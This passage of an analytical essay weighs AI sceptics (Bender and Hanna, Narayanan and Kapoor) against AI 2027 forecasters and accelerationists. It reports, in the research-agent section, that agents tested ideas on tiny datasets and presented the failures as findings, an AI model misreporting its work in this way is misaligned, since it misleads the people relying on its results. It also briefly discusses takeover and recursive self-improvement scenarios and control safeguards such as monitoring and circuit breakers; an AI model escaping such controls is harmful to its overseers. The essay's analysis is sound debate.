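Bender debated this in March 2025 with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, the lead author of a 2023 paper that claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises the debate. Bender argued that a chatbot's output makes sense only because its users interpret it. She said that anyone who claims a chatbot understands needs extraordinary evidence, including open training data, because without that data a test may measure how closely the system models text it has already seen. Bubeck replied that understanding depends on who is judging and that benchmarks can't show it. He said people should ask whether a chatbot has helped *them* to understand something.

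Bender's demand for open data is reasonable when a model passes a bar exam whose questions may be on the internet, but much less persuasive when a model produces a new proof of, say, the Riemann hypothesis. In his answer, Bubeck drops the question of understanding without saying so, but this doesn't weaken his case, because a tool can be useful without understanding anything.

The hostile review *"The AI Con" Con* makes this point against Bender and Hanna's 2025 book. It argues that they describe the AI of 2020, look only at text prediction and ignore what models gain from later training. It adds that brains also work by association, since neurons that fire together strengthen their links. That comparison is loose, because two systems can fit the same low-level description and have quite different abilities. But the review's argument doesn't depend on it, since knowing that a system predicts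 words doesn't tell you what it can't do.

Chess programs beat every human player without understanding what a king is. Similarly, a system that doesn't understand the words "bank account", in Bender's sense, might still be able to steal the money in one. Her argument about language is a good reason not to treat a chatbot as a person who means what they say and will answer for it. But it gives little reassurance about what such systems will be able to do, so the case against doom has to rest on the argument about power.

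### What "AI" sells

In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna define hype as exaggeration that makes people feel they must buy or invest early or miss out. It makes a manager fear that competitors will get ahead, or a teacher fear failing to prepare students for work. AI hype adds a popular fantasy about thinking machines, so buying software starts to seem like stepping into science fiction.

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term because it doesn't pick out a coherent set of technologies. Sellers use it when they profit from the belief that a machine can do tasks that require human judgement. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI. Bender and Hanna prefer to talk about automation and to ask exactly what a system automates. They distinguish five kinds: making decisions about bail or loans, classifying images, recommending films, transcribing or translating,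 and generating text or pictures. Calling all of these "AI" lets one product gain credibility from another. Someone who has enjoyed a fluent chatbot may be more willing to let unrelated software decide who gets welfare benefits.

*"The AI Con" Con* replies that hardly any word has a precise definition, and that things can explode even though "explosion" is hard to define. This refutes Bender and Hanna's suggestion that AGI can't be a serious prospect because nobody has defined it. It doesn't address their point about borrowed credibility, which is the most useful part of their book.

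In Bender and Hanna's history, the label "AI" was always a pitch. John McCarthy chose it for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, partly to keep out Norbert Wiener, who founded the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The new field then won military money by making large claims. Today the money comes mainly from investors. In the second quarter of 2024, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning, nearly half of what they invested that quarter. Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* in October 2025 that managers pass the hype on to their staff and use it as an excuse for layoffs they already wanted. *Working 9 to Hype*, an August 2026 episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, accuses chief executives of using "AI innovation" to hide job discrimination and a shift to gig work.

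Bender and Hanna give priority to harms that have already happened. In 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief. Three years later they held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar error. Teenagers use "undressing" apps to make fake pornography of their classmates. The Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to multiply its targets in Gaza. Bender and Hanna do accept some uses of machine learning, such as spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need most attention.

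Few of these examples involve chatbots, which supports their case for naming each technology separately. The examples also differ in whether the technology worked. The Detroit software failed and the police trusted it anyway, but the undressing apps do what their users want, and the Gospel helped an army choose targets faster. Critics who mainly tell people that AI doesn't work will have trouble warning them about harms from effective systems.

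### Two sides of one coin

*The AI Con* opens at a Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Estimates ran from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say these figures rest on fantasy, and call such talk a ruse that keeps the public in awe of the technology and distracted from its daily harms. Bender told KQED that doomers and boosters hold "the same position with just a different twist at the end". On this view, both believe that AI is a single thing, that it is coming whatever anyone does, and that it will be enormously powerful.

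The description fits company heads who warn about extinction while building the AI systems that they say could cause it. It fits poorly with the many safety advocates who want to stop that work, because people don't campaign to prevent what they think is inevitable. Hanna supported the comparison on KQED by saying that *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity, has a lead author who works at OpenAI. In fact that author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned in 2024, and had at first refused to promise not to criticise the company although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Bender and Hanna also reject alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because they say it presupposes that AI is inevitable. *"The AI Con" Con* answers that a government can plan for bioweapons without thinking them inevitable.

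Bender and Hanna have not softened their position since the book came out. In September 2026, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney reprinted the coin passage in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (2026) and regretted that policymakers were falling for "the narrative of Big Tech". That month's podcast episode, *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026), was just as scornful of the optimists, and criticised long blog posts by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg about "superhuman AI". After the November elections, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026) said that voters had rejected AI boosters and new data centres, and attacked leading Democrats for responding with closer ties to the industry and to "'AI safety' grifters".

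An alliance between the sceptics and those who warn about superintelligence would be attractive because both want to restrain the same companies. Bender and Hanna refuse it because they think every warning about superintelligence advertises the product. Whether they are right to refuse depends on whether this claim is true.

### Is extinction talk marketing?

Safety advocates reply that the warnings are older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably outstrip people and take control. Wiener, whom McCarthy had meant to keep out by choosing the label "AI", warned in 1960 that machines might pursue the goal we gave them instead of the one we really want. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. So the companies didn't invent the fear, though they could still be exploiting it.

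Critics also argue that a speaker's motive doesn't settle whether a claim is true. A drug company may print a warning to avoid lawsuits, and the drug may still be dangerous. Bender and Hanna do address whether the doomers' claims are true, arguing that the evidence for their scenarios is thin or non-existent. But they weaken this argument by describing the feared machines as "sentient". Safety advocates have long said that a machine could be dangerous without being conscious if it could carry out long plans towards the wrong goal.

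If fear sold AI so well, the industry would have no reason to discredit the people spreading it. Yet Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that parts of the industry are trying to do so. He describes a wave of online attacks on people who warn about AI, in which industry insiders and political groups promoted the idea that safety concerns are a "psyop", possibly run for the big technology companies. Johnston admits that the safety side also has well-funded groups behind it. His account doesn't rule out that some companies gain from alarm, since one that sells itself as careful may profit from fears that hurt its rivals.

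The warnings have also become a legal liability. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity. That makes the warnings expensive as marketing, although they might still pay for themselves if they attract enough investment. The marketing theory may well explain why some executives talk as they do. It explains much less about the warnings from Yoshua Bengio, a university professor, or Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

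Safety advocates answer the charge of distraction by saying that governments can deal with present and future harms together, and that some measures, such as outside audits and legal liability, would help with both. *"The AI Con" Con* adds that rogue AI would kill people in poor countries too, and that effective altruists, whose movement is closely tied to AI safety, fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year. This answers the accusation that such people ignore present suffering, but it doesn't show that lawmakers divide their time well. A Senate forum where everyone was first asked for their p(doom) is a fair example of what worries Bender and Hanna, though one forum isn't enough evidence for their claim that doom talk crowds out other concerns.

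### If it is a con, why do so many people use it?

Accelerationists point out that hundreds of millions of people choose to use chatbots, and many pay for them. It seems unlikely that all these users are wrong about what helps them. Bubeck made a mild version of this argument when he advised people to try the tools and judge their value for themselves.

Bender and Hanna answer that much of this use isn't voluntary, because bosses order staff to find ways to use AI. When people do choose it, Bender thinks they underestimate what they give up. A search for a medical question might return links to a university hospital, a television doctor and a patient forum. The reader can judge each source and may find community on the forum. A chatbot blends the sources into one answer, so the reader can't see where each part came from. Bender told KQED that she sees no reasonable use for ChatGPT-style chatbots,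 and at the museum she called synthetic text in schools, hospitals and courts worse than nothing.

It is hard to sustain the claim that a product is "worse than nothing" when so many people return to it in their own time. Its popularity does not prove that it is good for society, however, and use ordered by a manager is little evidence of its worth. Bender's own standard also permits more uses than she accepts. She accepts automatic transcription partly because the user can check the transcript against the recording. A programmer can likewise test a chatbot's code by running it, and a bilingual reader can check its translation.

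*"The AI Con" Con* argues that Bender and Hanna are inconsistent when they call AI useless but also fear that it will replace writers. Bender and Hanna have the stronger argument here, because an employer who believes the sales pitch, or who only wants to cut costs, can replace good writers with a tool that does the job badly.

### When critics attack "AI"

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) agree with Bender and Hanna that "AI" is historically a marketing term and that alarm "functions as sophisticated marketing hype". But they think protest often makes the same mistake as the marketing. Vandals at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, wrote "BURN THE DATA CENTERS" on its walls. Posters at demonstrations show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that attacking all this as one powerful thing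 called AI confirms the companies' story that such a thing exists.

Bender and Hanna compare the mood around AI to a moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for an outcry in which the press and the authorities exaggerate a threat and blame it on a marginal group. In this case, they say, the people exaggerating the threat run the AI companies, and they blame an imaginary version of their own software. Blaming "AI" for a decision also excuses whoever bought the system and chose to rely on it.

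Bender and Hanna partly escape this criticism because they ask readers to imagine scare quotes around "AI" and to name the technology they mean. But by calling artificial intelligence "a con" in their book, they still make a single judgment about many different things.

Luccioni and LaCroix go too far when they say that policy aimed at "AI" must fail. Medicines have no common essence either, but governments still regulate them by listing what the rules cover. Their own evidence also counts against the idea that protest mostly strengthens the companies. They report that opposition to data centres became one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 elections, and that San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted construction. Those campaigns targeted a particular kind of building and slowed its construction, including in places where many protesters would have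 said they were simply against AI.

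## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share Bender and Hanna's complaint that the word "AI" covers too many things, but they think many of those things work. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) defines AI snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised". They mainly criticise predictive AI, software that forecasts what will happen to a particular person to inform decisions about them. Courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and employers use it to guess which applicants will do well. They are less critical of generative AI, which produces text and images and which they consider useful, though unreliable and easy to misuse.

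### The Fragile Families Challenge

One of the book's main examples is a contest that the Princeton sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It drew on a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child around the year 2000. The contestants received nearly 13,000 variables about the families, collected up to the time the child was nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been through an eviction. They could see the answers for half the families. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose answers they had kept back:

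R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error ÷ the total squared error from guessing the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. Of the 160 teams, many of which used complex machine learning, the best scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. Three described the mother (her race, education and marital status), and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

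Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that how a person's life turns out depends largely on chance and on things no survey records. That is plausible, but complex models were also at a disadvantage in the contest because the data had about six times as many variables as families to learn from. With a larger dataset, these models might beat the regression by more. The result also provides little evidence about LLMs, so the case against expecting AGI soon needs a separate argument.

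### What slows each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that AI will spread slowly and take decades to transform society. They call it "normal" because they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under its control. They present this view as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it.

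Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns these into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social change that follows, although they often use "diffusion" for both. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, gives an example: building a new LLM is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

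Narayanan describes what slows each stage in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Invention slows when researchers herd around popular ideas, and for decades most of them neglected neural networks. Innovation is slow because a model that can do a task isn't necessarily reliable enough to sell. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but practising law is different from answering exam questions.

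Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow adoption. With colleagues, they examined about 50 uses of predictive AI, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still ran on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, because a sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The need for organisations to change slows adoption further. Factories gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they redesigned the whole building around electricity.

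These stages also feed back into each other. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, surpassed every human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades, because each version had to perform well enough on real roads before it could collect the data for the next. Narayanan and Kapoor think most valuable work is more like driving than chess.

Their figures on use are less decisive. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The survey researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. If so, low use was limiting the overall gain in 2024, and use can grow much faster than factories can rebuild.

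### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also address the worry that a superintelligent system could take over even if adoption is slow. They argue that the danger lies in power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence doesn't automatically bring it. People today are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better technology. AI could add to human power in the same way, provided people don't hand control to the machines. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a summary by the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, lists some of the safeguards they propose, such as monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each system only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

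Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would help much with most real problems. Calculation helps in chess, but elections depend partly on chance, so even a perfect forecaster would often get them wrong. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result suggests that human persuaders were far from the limit, though giving to charity isn't quite acting against your own interests.

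### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse. A criminal doesn't need to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Their case for staying calm about attacks therefore depends on whether defenders can keep up, and they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

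They prefer this to restricting the technology because they think AI will spread despite restrictions. Nuclear non-proliferation works, at great expense, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to control which models companies release and perhaps what researchers publish. The United States once tried to restrict encryption software, a technology that later made online banking possible.

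Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is computer security. Companies and governments responded to internet worms with better software, faster patching and rewards for people who report flaws. Defenders have also gained a lot from programs that find flaws far faster than people can, which have been freely available for years. For biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

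The comparison with computer security is less reassuring for biology, because there is no way to protect a population as quickly as a company can patch a server. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that the American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. Restricting a model for a few months could still be worthwhile if defenders used the time to prepare, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it might help in the short run.

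### From "snake oil" to STABL

In September 2025 the pair renamed their AI Snake Oil newsletter after the newer essay. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, so society can shape them at many points. They held that this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself.

By July 2026 the claim came with a condition. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, breaks the pattern. He added that he wasn't very worried about this, because no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Kapoor had already acknowledged that self-improvement would make their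 thesis more likely to be wrong, so this was mostly a change of emphasis, but it gave critics a clear way to test the thesis.

In November they founded a non-profit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) places STABL on a chart of how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing professions often take only the bottlenecks seriously. STABL aims to take both seriously. It expects AI to keep improving quickly, so few people would call its position sceptical.

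Some critics of the industry think that calling AI "normal" concedes too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Audrey Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, asks what changed between Narayanan and Kapoor writing about AI "snake oil" and calling AI "normal", and suggests that society may have got used to the deception. She grants that the pair want to counter the doomers, but argues that the word "normal" places AI in a story in which technology inevitably moves towards "progress", when in fact companies and armies choose what to build.

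Watters is wrong to say that "normal" means mundane, a reading the pair have repeatedly rejected. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own future. But her objection does show that they mostly take the use of AI for granted. They discuss at length how fast it should spread and under what controls, but say much less about whether a school or a welfare office should use it at all.

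### The AI 2027 authors' reply

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published the fullest reply from safety advocates, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that the most aggressive users determine how fast a technology spreads. Hospitals took years to buy sepsis software, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without going through their institutions. Doctors can consult a chatbot in ordinary conversation, as they would a colleague, so nobody has to redesign the hospital.

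The second part of the reply is more important. In *AI 2027*, the actors that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own products, so little stops them from adopting AI that can do AI research. If that research produced superintelligence, the superintelligence could help overcome the remaining bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It could also learn from fewer examples than today's AI. Teenagers learn to drive in months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns.

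The figures for doctors have the same weakness as other adoption surveys, since doctors can ask ChatGPT an occasional question without changing medicine much. But the point about AI companies challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument, because most of their examples of slow adoption come from hospitals, courts and roads, and an AI laboratory has few of the same obstacles. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AI can do AI research.

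### Can AI do AI research?

Narayanan and Kapoor helped to test this directly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credit, additional computing credit and full web access. The human authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

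They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help but made poor scientific decisions. They tested good ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. A repeat of one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way.

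Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They also had their own answers to the same questions, which they had spent months on. More time might not have helped the agents, though, since they didn't use the time they had. The bigger limitation is that stronger models have appeared since. The test shows that the summer's agents lacked research judgement, but it doesn't show that such judgement will take decades to arrive.

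Evidence from ordinary programming also suggests bottlenecks persist. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who compared how much code developers produced with how much software reached the public. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and find people who want it. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but their opponents also expect bottlenecks as long as AI can do only part of a job.

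METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, has the strongest evidence of rapid progress. It measures models by their time horizon. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

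Those 27 hours apply to tasks whose answers can be checked, as Lean checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Claude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress on such tasks doesn't carry over to open-ended work. But METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap between the two kinds of work may be narrowing.

Google DeepMind has given two accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company found no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, DeepMind's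 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

The October account deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, and an executive has reasons to make recent gains sound exciting. Both accounts could be true if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI now helps with much of the work. That would be self-improvement in a loose sense, without the runaway acceleration in *AI 2027*.

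### Shorter forecasts and common ground

The AI Futures Project has drawn a much stronger conclusion from the evidence. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's central estimate for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) barely changed the forecast, but in November the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* shortened the estimates sharply. The forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

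Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. That is the right thing to measure, but it is weak support for such a confident forecast, especially when DeepMind had reported no such effect a month earlier. The same group had lengthened its timelines during 2025.

A year before that update, the two sides published their points of agreement in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). They use "strong AGI" for AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. They agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it will no longer be one if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use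 in the world.

Both sides also accept that alignment is unsolved, and neither would let current AI systems control critical infrastructure autonomously. They want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they agree that rapid self-improvement inside a secretive company would be dangerous.

These policy agreements have lasted better than the shared forecast. In 2025 everyone involved expected strong AGI to arrive no earlier than 2029, but the AI 2027 team no longer expects this. Someone undecided between the two timelines could still support all of these policies.

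### The accelerationists' reply

Accelerationists object to the bottlenecks. In *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment* (2023), Andreessen argued that regulation already makes AI effectively illegal in most of the economy, including much of health care and education. His argument resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion, but he blames the rules. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which he published that October, goes further, claiming that preventing AI that could have saved people "is a form of murder".

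Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of this. Narayanan's slides advise governments to "promote diffusion", and Kapoor and colleagues criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, perhaps by simulating some of it on computers. If an AI system finds a good drug in a week but the trials take eight years, patients will die waiting, so it is reasonable to ask whether the trials need to take that long.

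This agreement makes Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow diffusion less certain, because governments that took their advice would speed diffusion up. Second Thoughts makes a related point, describing their thesis as partly a prediction and partly a choice to remain careful.

In his manifesto, Andreessen lists "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety" among the ideas he opposes. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think some limits on experimenting with people should stay, even when those limits slow the technology down. The sepsis tool shows why, because a hospital that had trusted the company's figures would have missed most of the patients it was trying to save.
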